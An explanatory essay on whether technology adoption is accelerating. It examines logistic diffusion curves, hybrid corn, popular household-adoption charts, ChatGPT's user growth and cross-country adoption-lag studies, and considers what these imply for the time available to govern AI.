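# Is technology adoption accelerating, and how much time does that leave for governing AI?

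## What does it mean for a technology to spread, and how is its speed measured?

Technology diffusion is the growing use of a new tool, product or technique across a population, such as the households of one country or all the countries of the world. People often claim that each new technology spreads faster than the last, and in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) they usually add that lawmakers cannot keep up. Both claims are hard to test as stated, because "spread" can refer to several events that may be decades apart, and "faster" can describe any of them.

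The telephone shows how far apart these stages can be. PBS's *Telephones*, a page by the American public broadcaster, dates the invention to 1876, while the Connecticut history page *First Commercial Telephone Exchange* gives 1875. Invention marks only the point at which a technology works. Deployment means making it available to users, whether or not they take it up, and for the telephone this began commercially in 1877, when Alexander Graham Bell's backers founded a company. It had leased 3,000 telephones by the end of the year, according to IEEE's *Alexander Graham Bell*, a history by the engineering society. Early customers leased telephones in pairs, for example to connect a home with a business, and had to find telegraph contractors to string the wire. The first commercial exchange opened in New Haven, Connecticut, in January 1878.

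Adoption is the decision of a person, firm or country to start using a technology, such as by leasing a telephone. Diffusion is the accumulation of these decisions over time, and for the telephone it was slow. Soon after 1879, Bell's company was leasing 133,000 telephones in a country of 50 million people, roughly one for every 375. The US Census Bureau (2003), in *Selected Communications Media*, puts the share of American households with a telephone at 35.0% in 1920, and it did not pass 90% until 1970. Other countries first had to wait for the telephone to arrive. The economists Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, estimate that it took 50 years on average to reach a country after its invention, a delay known as the adoption lag.

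### The logistic curve and the growth duration

If one plots the share of users against time, the line usually resembles a stretched S: a slow start, a steep middle, then a flattening. The most common formula for that shape is the logistic curve:

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the level of use in year t, and e is the constant, about 2.718. L is the ceiling, the level at which use finally settles. The midpoint, t0, is the year in which use reaches half of L and the yearly gain is largest. The steepness k, or diffusion speed, is a rate per year. While use is still far below the ceiling, it grows almost exponentially at rate k.

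Few people can picture a value of k, so researchers convert it into the growth duration, the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The conversion takes a few lines of algebra. When s is 10% of L, the denominator of the formula must equal 10, so e^(−k(t − t0)) = 9 and t = t0 − ln(9)/k. When s is 90% of L, the denominator must equal 10/9, so e^(−k(t − t0)) = 1/9 and t = t0 + ln(9)/k. Subtracting the earlier date from the later one gives

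growth duration = 2 ln(9)/k = ln(81)/k ≈ 4.39/k

Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, fitted this curve to national records of 112 technologies and found a median k of 0.16. Dividing 4.39 by 0.16 gives 27.5 years. The newest technology in their data, which reached the market in 2011, has a k of 0.61, which gives 7.2 years. In the early phase, the number of users doubles about every four years at k = 0.16 and about every 14 months at k = 0.61.

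The parameter k measures how steep the curve is relative to the technology's own ceiling, L, so a high k does not mean that many people are adopting. At the midpoint the yearly gain is kL/4. A product with k = 0.61 that will only ever reach 10% of households therefore adds 1.5 percentage points in its best year, while a product with k = 0.16 that will reach everybody adds 4 points. The word "accelerating" is also ambiguous. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns that levels, logarithms and growth rates imply different notions of speed. On a logistic curve the percentage growth rate falls from the start, while the number of new users each year rises until the midpoint. Before the midpoint, two analysts can therefore look at the same technology in the same year and correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether adoption is speeding up or slowing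 down.

### Hybrid corn

The classic application is Griliches (1957), *Hybrid Corn*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago. Hybrid corn is seed bred by crossing selected inbred lines, and it yielded about 15 to 20% more than the older open-pollinated varieties. Griliches took the yearly percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 American states and 132 smaller districts, and fitted a logistic curve to each series. Each curve summarized adoption in its area with three numbers: the origin (the date at which the area reached 10% of its ceiling), the slope (k in the formula above), and the ceiling itself.

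Iowa's curve has an origin of 1936, a slope of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100% of acreage. Alabama's has an origin of 1948, a slope of 0.51 and a ceiling of 80%. These slopes give growth durations of a little over four years for Iowa and between eight and nine for Alabama.

Griliches argued that for most of the gap, Alabama's farmers had no suitable hybrid corn to adopt. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding, and breeders had to develop a suitable strain for each locality. The key step, the double cross, dates from 1918 in Connecticut, where some hybrid seed was on sale in 1920. Seed became available in substantial commercial quantities only in the early 1930s, and first in the Corn Belt, because seed companies expected the largest market there. Good hybrids reached the South only in the mid-1940s. The twelve years between the two origins are therefore mostly a delay in deployment, and only the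 gentler slope describes how farmers behaved once they had the choice.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains the slope in economic terms too. A 15 to 20% improvement in yield adds more bushels on rich land than on poor land, so farmers with high yields and large corn fields gained more from switching and switched sooner. Where the gain was small or uncertain, as in the dry western parts of Kansas and Nebraska, the ceiling stayed low too. Measures of living standards, which sociologists favoured, did not help Griliches explain the differences between states, though he admitted that "poor people and poor corn" went together so closely that the two explanations were hard to separate.

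### Why the curve is S-shaped

Under the logistic curve, yearly growth equals k × s × (1 − s/L), so it is proportional both to the level already reached and to the distance still to go. In "epidemic" models, this is because people learn about a technology from those who already use it. Growth is slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, fastest in the middle, and slow again at the end, when few people remain who have not heard of the technology.

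"Probit" models explain adoption without any learning. In these models, potential adopters differ in how much they gain from a technology. A large farm, for example, gains more from a tractor than a small one. If most potential adopters are close to the average, then as the price falls or the product improves, adoption becomes worthwhile first for a few, then for the many in the middle, and finally for the few who gain least. The total number of adopters again follows an S-curve.

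Both processes produce much the same curve, so you cannot tell from a good fit which of them is at work. Griliches treated the logistic as a "summary device", a somewhat more sophisticated kind of average. He later noted that it takes time as essentially exogenous, so use rises because the years pass, and nothing in the formula responds to a price cut, a subsidy or a ban.

### Share of adopters and intensity of use

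A farmer who tries hybrid seed on one field counts as an adopter, and so does one who plants nothing else. In the Iowa records that Griliches used, almost no farmer planted all their corn acreage with hybrid seed on the first try, and new users started with larger shares only late in the process. The share of farmers who had tried the seed was therefore well above the share of corn acreage planted with it.

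Economists call the share of people who have adopted a technology the extensive margin, and how intensively adopters use it the intensive margin. In Comin and Mestieri's example, bank card transactions per person equal the share of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder. The telephone figures that PBS gives for 1900 can be split the same way. Americans made about 38 calls per person that year on only 18 lines per thousand people, or roughly six calls a day per line. The telephone had few adopters, mostly businesses, but they used it heavily.

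The S-curve, or logistic curve, often fits poorly when the measure of adoption includes how intensively people use a technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and concluded that technologies measured this way do not follow a logistic curve. Comin and Mestieri report that the curve fit poorly in 2,084, or 53%, of the 3,921 combinations of technology and country that could be tested. In 1,098 of those cases, the problem was that the level at which adoption would top out kept rising. This can happen because the kilowatt-hours a person uses or the miles a person flies have no fixed limit like the 100% limit on a share. In other cases, the fitted curve placed adoption before the invention or sloped downward, as it did for cars per person in Tanzania, where the population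 grew faster than the number of cars.

The curves for hybrid corn track acreage, which depends on how much each farmer plants as well as on how many farmers plant it. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, describes them as showing only the share of adopters, which is not quite right. A logistic curve still fits, probably because acreage is a share of a fixed total and so has a natural ceiling.

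Comin and Mestieri use a different curve for measures with no fixed upper limit, such as electricity output. On a logarithmic scale, electricity output in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya looks like the same curve shifted right and down by different amounts. The shift to the right gives the adoption lag, or how much later a country took up the technology. The shift downward gives the shortfall in intensity of use, or how much less the country uses it.

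The share of people who use a technology can also fall. The proportion of American households with a telephone fell from 41.6% in 1929 to 31.3% in 1933, and the proportion of farms with one fell from 38.7% in 1920 to 25.0% in 1940, according to the US government table *Telephone-Farms Reporting, by Divisions and States*. A logistic curve with a positive k can only rise, and researchers deal with such series partly by leaving them out. Greene and colleagues kept 1,750 of their 5,990 national series, discarding those that the curve fitted loosely, those in decline and those with k above 1, which they considered implausibly fast. That limit would have narrowly excluded hybrid corn in Iowa, which had a k of 1.02.

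Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the S-curve. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, compared 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found their curves remarkably alike. Using a more flexible curve related to the logistic, they could typically forecast final outcomes to within a factor of two, even from 5% diffusion. But *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) finds that wind and solar power grow in pulses, and that simpler measures of growth phases predict them better than fitted S-curve parameters do. The technologies in the first study had all matured, so it offers little evidence about those that stall halfway. A factor of two is also a wide margin for anyone deciding when to act, since it is the difference between a technology in a third of all homes and one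 in two thirds.

### Four meanings of "faster"

Someone who says that one technology spread faster than another may be comparing any of the quantities below. The television and cable figures come from the Census Bureau's series, and the corn figures from Griliches.

| "Faster" as | What one measures | Two cases that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrival | Adoption lag: years from invention to arrival in a place | Hybrid corn after 1918: 18 years to Iowa, 30 to Alabama |
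| Steeper growth | Growth duration: years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | In the United States, about 11 years for television, about 23 for cable television |
| Higher ceiling | Level at which use settles | 98% of households for television; 68% of television households for cable |
| Deeper use | Intensity of use per adopter | A firm in which one worker uses a technology and a firm in which all do; each counts as one adopter |

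Technologies can rank differently on different measures of spread. The video recorder spread through American homes about as steeply as television, in roughly ten years, but levelled off at a lower share, around 86% of homes with a television. Studies of long-run trends usually estimate one or two of these measures, and a finding that adoption lags have shrunk does not by itself imply that technologies spread more steeply once they arrive.

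Governance lag is the time between a technology creating a need for rules and enforceable rules meeting that need. Its length depends on when the need begins, and different meanings of "faster" can give different dates. If a single user can do serious harm, the need begins at deployment, so an earlier arrival leaves less time even if adoption then grows slowly. If harm grows with the number of users, the need begins later, after some adoption, and the growth duration determines how much the harm increases while legislators draft rules. If harm comes from heavy use, counting adopters may date the need years too early. The adoption ceiling limits how large the problem can become.

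If a town needed a rule about wires over its streets as soon as it had a telephone exchange, New Haven needed one in 1878. A national rule on household service might not have been necessary until half of American homes had a telephone, in 1946. On those assumptions, a law passed in 1946 would have come 68 years late for the wires and on time for the households.

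## Do the popular charts show that adoption is speeding up?

Most of the evidence cited for accelerating adoption comes from a few charts, which newspapers, banks and websites have copied from one another since the 1990s. The best known appeared in the *New York Times* in February 2008 with *You Are What You Spend* (Cox and Alm, 2008), an opinion article by an economist and a writer at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, who wanted to show that goods once reserved for the rich had reached almost everyone. The chart, by the designer Nicholas Felton, plots the share of American households that owned each of a range of products, and the lines for later products mostly rise more steeply than those for electricity or the telephone. The *Harvard Business Review* redrew it to argue that adoption is speeding up, and the World Economic Forum (2018) ran a version with many of the older technologies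 removed. In *The Illusion of Acceleration*, the business blogger at Reaction Wheel looked for the source of the data and found only vague citations, one of which read "Authors' calculations", though the figures roughly match those that others have since compiled.

Another chart shows the number of years from each technology's invention until a quarter of Americans used it. The figures come from the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. *The Economist* charted them in March 2014, and the Pew Research Center reprinted the chart in *Chart of the Week* (DeSilver, 2014), under a headline about the "ever-accelerating" rate of adoption. Cox and Alm had published a similar list in the Dallas Fed's 1996 annual report.

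Lists of "years to 50 million users" usually give radio 38 years, television 13 and the internet four. In 2023 a similar claim circulated, that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months.

These charts measure speed in different ways. Felton's curves show how steeply ownership grew in one country. Kurzweil's numbers cover both the wait between invention and sale and the early growth that followed. The 50 million lists and the ChatGPT chart show the time taken to reach a fixed number of people, whatever share of the population that is.

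### Where the clock starts

In April 2014 the news site Vox used Kurzweil's figures to argue that Americans were adopting technology more quickly than ever. Gizmodo replied a day later with *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* (2014). Vox's graph started radio in 1897 and television in 1926, when both were still experimental and nobody could buy a set, but it started the mobile phone in 1983 and the internet in 1991, when the public could get them. By the rule used for radio, the internet should start in 1969, with the first message sent over its forerunner, the Arpanet. When Gizmodo redrew the graph with more consistent dates, the steady trend toward faster adoption disappeared. Vox first edited its article without telling readers, then acknowledged a further change and replaced the Kurzweil figures with government data, but it kept its conclusion.

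The list in Cox and Alm (1996), *The Economy at Light Speed*, can be checked in a similar way. Adding its waiting times to its invention dates gives the year in which each technology reached a quarter of the population. The table below times four technologies from an early date and again from the date of public availability. The public availability dates for radio, television and the internet come from Hannemyr's *The Internet as Hyperbole* (2003), a study of where the 50 million lists came from. The early dates for the internet and the mobile phone come from Gizmodo.

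| Technology | Reached a quarter of Americans | Years since an early working version | Years since public availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1928 | 22 (from 1906) | 8 (from 1920) |
| Television | 1952 | 26 (from 1926) | 7 (from 1945) |
| Mobile phone | 1996 | about 21 (from the mid-1970s) | 13 (from 1983) |
| Internet | 1998 | 29 (from 1969) | 9 (from 1989) |

Neither column shows newer technologies spreading faster. The acceleration appears when the columns are mixed, with radio and television timed from early experiments but the mobile phone and the internet from public availability. Mixed this way, Vox's dates give waits of 31, 26, 13 and 7 years. All the dates are debatable, and Hannemyr lists seven defensible starting dates for the internet alone, from 1964 to 1993. The 1998 date for the internet was also a forecast, since Cox and Alm were writing in 1997.

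By Cox and Alm's count, the video recorder took 34 years from invention to reach a quarter of homes and the microwave oven took 30, both longer than radio or television. They explained this by moving the start date to the arrival of the microchip in 1971, from which both took only 15 years. The *Harvard Business Review* article, as Reaction Wheel quotes it, contrasts the decades the telephone needed to reach half of households with "five years or less" for the mobile phone. But by Cox and Alm's count the mobile phone took 13 years to reach a quarter, so five years can describe only the steep part of its adoption curve.

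Gizmodo suggested measuring how long a product takes to go from about 5% of households to 50%, which avoids the need for an invention date. Television went from 2% of American homes in 1949 to 59% in 1954, which Gizmodo judged faster than the internet. The refrigerator went from 8% in 1930 to 44% by the end of the decade, during the Depression. These examples show that fast adoption is not new, but three or four products are too few to show that adoption of the typical product has not sped up.

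### Households, people and accounts

Cox and Alm measured most products by the share of households that owned one. For cars, they divided the number of vehicles by the number of people aged 16 and over, and for mobile phones, they divided the number of phones by the number of registered passenger cars. For aeroplanes, they compared the miles flown per person each year with the 1996 level. Their figure of 64 years for the aeroplane therefore means that in 1967 Americans flew a quarter as many miles per person as in 1996. The figure would have been lower if Americans had flown less in 1996.

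The 50 million lists count users instead of measuring the share of people who use a technology, which favours recent technologies because populations grow. Fifty million people were about 40% of Americans in 1930 and under 20% in 1999. The figures were also wrong. Hannemyr traced them to a graph in a 1997 Morgan Stanley report on internet retailing, which the US Department of Commerce turned into 38 years for radio, 13 for television and four for the internet in April 1998. A report for the European Commission copied the sentence that October. By January 1999 a supplement to the *Observer* gave 37 years for radio, 15 for television and just over three for the web. A group of scientists then presented those numbers as worldwide, although the original graph covered only the United States. The graph showed 50 million American radio users and 45 million television users in 1960, whereas Hannemyr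 estimates 149 million and 142 million.

In Hannemyr's recount, ten years after each medium started, radio had 56 million American users, television 80 million and the internet 79 million. Only the telephone was slow, taking about 43 years to reach 50 million. The method is rough because it counts every member of a household as a user, but that probably overstates internet use more than radio use, since a whole family could easily use one radio. Hannemyr later noted that a 2004 paper in a leading computing journal had still cited the study as proof that the internet spread far faster than earlier media.

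### Price and infrastructure

A refrigerator cost $800 in 1916, or 3,162 hours of a factory worker's wages, according to the Dallas Fed's *Time Well Spent* (1997). That is about a year and a half of full-time work. Cox and Alm estimate that buying a mobile phone took 456 hours of work in 1984 and four hours in 2008. ChatGPT was free to try, and people could open it on a computer or phone they already owned.

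Older technologies also spread more slowly because many homes lacked electricity. The blog Observational Epidemiology noted in 2012 that radio had reached nearly every American home with electricity in about a decade, which would make it one of the fastest adoptions on record. Other figures fit this. About 68% of American homes had electricity in 1929, according to Gizmodo. By 1935 the same share had a radio, up from 10% in 1925, according to *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating—Because You’ve Been Watching Too Many TED Talks*, an article from ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank.

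Price and infrastructure are better read as explanations of the acceleration than as reasons to dismiss it, which is how critics often present them. If new products spread quickly because people are richer and the cables are already in the ground, a regulator still has just as little time. These explanations give a reason to expect fast adoption of software that runs on existing devices, and much less reason to expect it of robots or anything else that people must buy and install.

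### Products and technologies

The Felton chart puts products such as the video recorder beside whole technologies such as electricity. Products late in a line of development spread easily because people and businesses have already adjusted to earlier ones. The Computer Boys' *Dangerous S-Curves Ahead!*, a reply to Vox by a teacher of the history of computing, gives the example of the iPod. Consumers adopted it much faster than they had adopted the Sony Walkman, but the Walkman had already accustomed people and music publishers to portable recorded music, and the phonograph had introduced recorded music itself, which was a harder step.

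Reaction Wheel builds this into a theory of waves. Early products in a wave, such as electric lighting, spread slowly because the things they depend on are missing. Later products spread fast, and then a new wave starts slowly. The personal computer fits the theory. It took 15 years to go from 25% to 75% of American households, compared with six for radio and five for television, even though it arrived decades later. If this is right, a chart that ends late in a wave will always seem to show acceleration. But one example does not prove a cycle, and the theory also allows for a slow overall acceleration across waves.

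Fast adoption is also a poor predictor of lasting importance. The electric carving knife reached about a third of American households in roughly seven years. The electric blender took three times as long, but it is now in far more homes.

How quickly AI has been adopted depends on whether one measures a product or a technology. The two-month figure is for ChatGPT, a product. If the technology is the large language model, one could start counting from OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. If it is language models in general, adoption has taken decades.

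### The products that are missing

Survivorship bias arises when people count only the technologies that succeeded. In the 2012 comments on Statistical Modeling, the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, one reader asked where the hula hoop was on Felton's chart. Another noted that the stove's curve was nearly flat from 1900 to 1915, and that a product spreading that slowly today might also reach most homes eventually, but nobody would yet think it worth plotting. The chart can therefore include slow successes among older technologies, but hardly ever among recent ones.

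ITIF lists some recent products that the charts leave out. Home robots went on sale in 2002, Fitbit's wearable trackers in 2007, consumer 3D printers in 2010 and virtual-reality goggles in 2015, and none was in close to half of American homes when ITIF wrote. ITIF also reviewed the consultancy Gartner's past lists of promising technologies, and named mesh networks, home health monitoring and mobile robots among those on the 2009 list that had not taken off a decade later. ITIF chose its examples to make a case, just as the chart-makers did. It also oddly counted biometrics among the failures from the 2000 list, though millions of people were unlocking their phones with a fingerprint when it wrote. A fair test would track every technology launched in a given year.

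Some technologies also spread and then decline. Electric cars were popular in the early twentieth century and peaked around 1920. A chart that starts with their revival shows a smooth S-curve and omits the earlier rise and fall.

### ChatGPT's first 100 million users

The chart of ChatGPT's first two months usually compares it with Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Netflix. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, call it perhaps the most misleading "rapid adoption" meme. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until a user's friends join, while a chatbot is useful to its first user. Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and charged a subscription. The chart usually omits Pokémon Go and Threads, which grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads turned out to be "something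 of a dud".

Their larger objection is that two months is too short to show whether people have changed how they work, which takes much longer than trying a well-publicized product out of curiosity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", since hundreds of millions of people can have access to a capability that few of them use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

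They also observe that ChatGPT apparently grew only from 100 million to 200 million users in its next year, so growth slowed soon after the chart ends. It then sped up again. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million that December and 500 million in April 2025. The two counts for early 2024 disagree, perhaps because companies sometimes report weekly users and sometimes monthly users. With either count, the first two months predicted later growth better than the sceptics expected, though nobody could have inferred from them how heavily people would use the product.

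### Epoch AI's refit of the household data

Epoch AI also estimated the trend in the household chart. Using data from Felton and another chart-maker, Karl Hartig, it calculated how long each technology took to reach 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of American households, and fitted a line for each level. The time to reach 70% fell from around 40 years for a technology from 1900 to around 17 years for one from 2000. But the time to reach 10% rose slightly among the technologies that reached all four levels, and was flat among all the technologies in the data. In this data, then, the speeding up came as technologies spread from a minority of homes to most of them.

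If the lines continued, a technology launched in 2022 would reach 10% of households in about 8 years, 30% in 10.5, 50% in 12 and 70% in 13. For a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, going from 10% to 70% in five years implies a diffusion speed k of (ln 9 + ln(7/3))/5, or about 0.61. That is nearly four times the median of 0.16 that Greene and colleagues found across countries.

ChatGPT, launched in late 2022, spread much faster. Epoch estimates that 10% of Americans used it weekly within just under two years, and 30% about six months later. In March 2025, 7.4% used it daily. These figures are approximate because Epoch derived them by multiplying ChatGPT's reported users by the American share of visits to its website. The comparison also uses individuals for ChatGPT but households for earlier technologies. Since one user is enough to count a whole household, a household measure would probably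 have made ChatGPT look faster still. Counting from GPT-3's release adds about two years, but ChatGPT still reached 10% in half the predicted time.

Epoch cautions that the data cover mainly notable consumer electronics, which may be the wrong comparison for a chatbot. Comparing ChatGPT, one of the fastest launches ever, with the average of past successes also introduces a selection effect. Epoch admits that keeping only technologies that reached all four levels introduces a bias, but says this does not substantially change its conclusions. However, the alternative fit it describes is for the 10% level, and the bias is most serious at 70%.

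The reason is truncation, the bias that arises because a young technology has had no time to show long lags. The household data end in 2005, so a technology launched in 1980 could enter the fit only by reaching 70% within 25 years, whereas one launched in 1900 had more than a century. That alone would tend to tilt the line downward, even if speeds had never changed. The estimate of 17 years for 2000 is already an extrapolation, since it implies reaching 70% in 2017, 12 years after the data end. The trend also cannot continue for long, because at the same rate of decline the time to reach 70% would drop below the time to reach 10% around 2040, which is impossible.

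The household charts therefore give modest support to one kind of acceleration. Among products that most American homes eventually bought, later ones tended to spread faster once they had a foothold, though truncation makes it hard to tell how much faster. The charts offer no good evidence that new products gain that foothold sooner. They also cover only one rich country, where many of these technologies first went on sale, so records from many countries are needed to show whether the wait for a technology to arrive elsewhere has shortened.

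## Do new technologies reach countries sooner than they used to?

Economists usually measure how soon technologies reach a country by the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival there. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries, and found that newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017; journal version 2018) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. In 2026, Fink and colleagues extended the list to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), again in 139 countries, and found an average of 41 years.

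The three averages agree partly because the three teams used nearly the same method and mostly the same historical records. They are closer to one result updated twice than to three independent confirmations, so their reliability depends heavily on how the method works.

### Inferring an arrival date from a curve

For most technologies, nobody recorded the year in which each country first used them. The surviving records are yearly totals, such as the tonnage of a country's steamships, and they may start decades after the first ship. Comin and Hobijn therefore infer the arrival date from how the totals grow. They treat a technology as a stream of successive versions. The first few versions to reach a country each add a lot, so use grows quickly, but later ones add less and growth settles to a steady long-run trend. Fast but slowing growth therefore suggests a recent arrival.

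In simplified form, the model is

log of use = country constant + income effects + common trend + c × ln(years since arrival)

The last term produces the curvature. The logarithm of n rises by roughly 1/n a year, and with Comin and Mestieri's average parameters, c is close to 1 for technologies counted in units of equipment. The last term therefore adds about 10% a year to use ten years after arrival, and about 2% a year fifty years after arrival. If use in a country is growing 10 percentage points a year faster than trend and income can explain, the technology probably arrived about ten years earlier.

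Applying this requires knowing the trend and c. Comin and Hobijn estimate both from American data, which they consider the most reliable, and assume the estimates hold everywhere. For each other country, they then find the arrival date and the constant that best fit the curve to the data. The adoption lag is the arrival date minus the invention date, and the constant measures intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri start from the United States, Britain and France instead. When they let c differ between countries, they could not reject the common value in 94% of cases, which gives the assumption some support.

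The example of steamships comes from a draft of the first paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008). They date the technology from an American patent of 1788 and estimate that it arrived in the United States in 1813 (a lag of 25 years), Argentina in 1868 (80 years), Japan in 1901 (113 years) and Nigeria in 1959 (171 years). Japan had more steamship tonnage than Argentina, but its estimated arrival is later because its tonnage was growing more steeply.

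An estimated arrival date is thus not a record of first use, although the *World Intellectual Property Report* (WIPO, 2026) defines the lag as the time to "first recorded adoption". The curve used to estimate the Japanese date explains only 14% of the variation in the series because the Second World War destroyed almost all of Japan's merchant fleet.

### Two centuries of estimates

In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was on average 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later. The lag shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so neither computers nor post-war globalization can have started the trend. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend cannot continue forever. The internet's lag was later estimated at six years, and at the draft's rate a technology invented 14 years after the internet would have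 no lag.

Delays shrank most for places that used to adopt technologies late. The telegraph reached sub-Saharan Africa 30 years later than the average country, and passenger aviation reached it 22 years later. For the most recent technologies in that study, the gap was one or two years. Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan often waited longer than sub-Saharan Africa for technologies invented before 1950, but they got later ones about as quickly as rich OECD countries did.

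Comin and Mestieri estimate that for each year later a technology was invented, its adoption lag is 0.76% shorter in a group of 17 "Western" countries, which includes Japan, and 1.06% shorter in the rest of the world, so the lags converge. Fink and colleagues find a wider difference between advanced economies (0.68%) and developing ones (1.22%). At their rates, the lag halves for every 102 years of later invention in advanced economies and every 57 years in developing ones.

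However, the paper's fitted lines for rich and developing countries cross at about 1980. Taken literally, they imply that developing countries now get new technologies before rich countries do, which contradicts the paper's finding that advanced economies consistently adopt first. The line for developing countries is therefore probably too steep, at least for recent decades.

The table gives the average lag for 13 of the 31 technologies, and the number of countries behind each average.

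| Technology | Dated from | Average lag in years | Countries with a usable estimate, out of those with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 25 of 34 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 38 of 63 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 49 of 139 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 of 121 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 of 62 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 71 of 73 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 of 64 |
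| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 21 of 26 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 | 32 of 53 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 of 45 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 of 54 |

Only 1,275 of the 2,233 estimates, or 57%, passed the quality filter. To pass, an estimate had to be statistically significant and could not place a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. In Comin and Mestieri's study, 65% passed.

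The failures are unlikely to be random. Comin and Hobijn trace them to noisy data, to records that begin long after the technology arrived, and to countries where growth in use sped up instead of slowing, as in some African countries after decolonization or civil war. The averages for the telephone and for 2G therefore describe a minority of countries, mostly those with orderly records. The filter also lets negative lags through. A tenth of the usable 4G estimates put its arrival about a year or more before its commercial launch.

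### The newest technologies

Fink and colleagues write in their abstract that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match their table, where the only technologies invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G. Their lags are seven and two years, an average of about five. Technologies invented from 1950 onwards have an average lag of 16 or 17 years, so the "2000" in the abstract may be a mistake for 1950.

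The paper also reports that lags have shortened faster since 1990, by 5.7% for each later year of invention, compared with 0.9% before. But the only technologies in the data from after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and operators could build each generation partly on the masts and customers of the one before.

Fink and colleagues measure the three networks by the number of people living within range of a signal. This is a measure of deployment rather than use, because a person can live within range of a 4G mast without owning a phone. Coverage cannot exceed the whole population, so its growth slows as it approaches that limit. The method treats slowing growth as a sign that a technology arrived long ago, so it may estimate too early an arrival date, and too short a lag, for a network that covers a country quickly.

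The starting dates are inconsistent too, as in the popular charts. The lag for mobile phones is counted from 1973, a decade before Americans could buy one, whereas the lags for 2G, 3G and 4G are counted from when the first network opened to customers. Counted from 1983, the average lag for mobile phones would be four years instead of 14. The lags from the first mobile phones to 4G would then be four, eight, seven and two years, with no steady decline.

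The estimated arrival dates are also suspiciously close to the first year of the data. Adding the average lag to the invention date gives an average arrival of 1999 for 2G (records begin in 2000), 2008 for 3G (2007), 2011 for 4G (2012) and 2010 for electric cars (2010). All four estimates may largely reflect when an international agency started counting.

Solar power and electric cars do not fit the trend. Solar power's average lag is 56 years, longer than the telephone's. WIPO attributes the electric car's 37-year lag to the need for charging networks and grid capacity, and to the late start of government incentives. That is plausible, but the lags also depend on the starting dates chosen. The electric car's lag starts with a 1973 General Motors prototype, although electric cars had already spread and declined in the early twentieth century. Solar power's lag starts with a silicon cell made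 at Bell Labs in 1954, when electricity from such cells cost far too much to compete with a power station. Much of both lags is therefore the time the technologies took to become good and cheap enough to be worth importing.

The recent technologies with short lags mostly handle information, while those with long lags generate power or move people. If the sample included more recent machinery, the decline in lags might look gentler. All 31 technologies also succeeded, so the sample has the same survivorship bias as the household charts.

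Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) make stronger claims in *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, a post for general readers, than in their paper. They claim that each generation of technology spreads "exponentially faster" than the one before, and that steamships took 117 years "to achieve global adoption". But the 117 years is an adoption lag, the time steamships took to arrive in the average country in the sample. Most of that country's shipping might not have run on steam until long afterwards.

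### Truncation

Even with perfect dates and measures, truncation would make recent technologies seem to spread faster than they do. 4G dates from 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no recorded lag can exceed 14 years. Suppose the true lags ranged evenly from 0 to 30 years, with an average of 15. By 2023, 4G would have reached just under half of all countries, and the average lag among those countries would be seven years.

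Under the same assumption, 3G, with 22 years of data, would show an average lag of 11 years, and 2G, with 32 years, would show the full 15. To a researcher comparing the three networks, lags would appear to fall from 15 years to 11 to seven, although the actual lags had not changed.

In practice the limit is tighter, because a country's curve has to run for some years before it shows any curvature. Comin and Hobijn used only series with more than ten annual observations. The 4G records begin in 2012, so under that rule a country whose series started after 2013 would be excluded, and lags much above four years could not be observed. Countries where a technology arrives late are the most likely to be missing, and only 32 of the 139 countries have a usable estimate for 4G. Because of truncation, WIPO left some data out of its chart of how quickly patents are cited abroad, but its chart of adoption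 lags includes 4G and even generative AI.

The earlier studies have the same problem. Comin and Hobijn's data run to 2003, which allows a lag of up to 215 years for steamships but only 30 for personal computers. If Comin and Mestieri's series end at about the same date, their average lags of 110 years for ships and 14 for computers are each about half the longest possible lag. Truncation would produce this pattern, with average lags shrinking in proportion to the time available.

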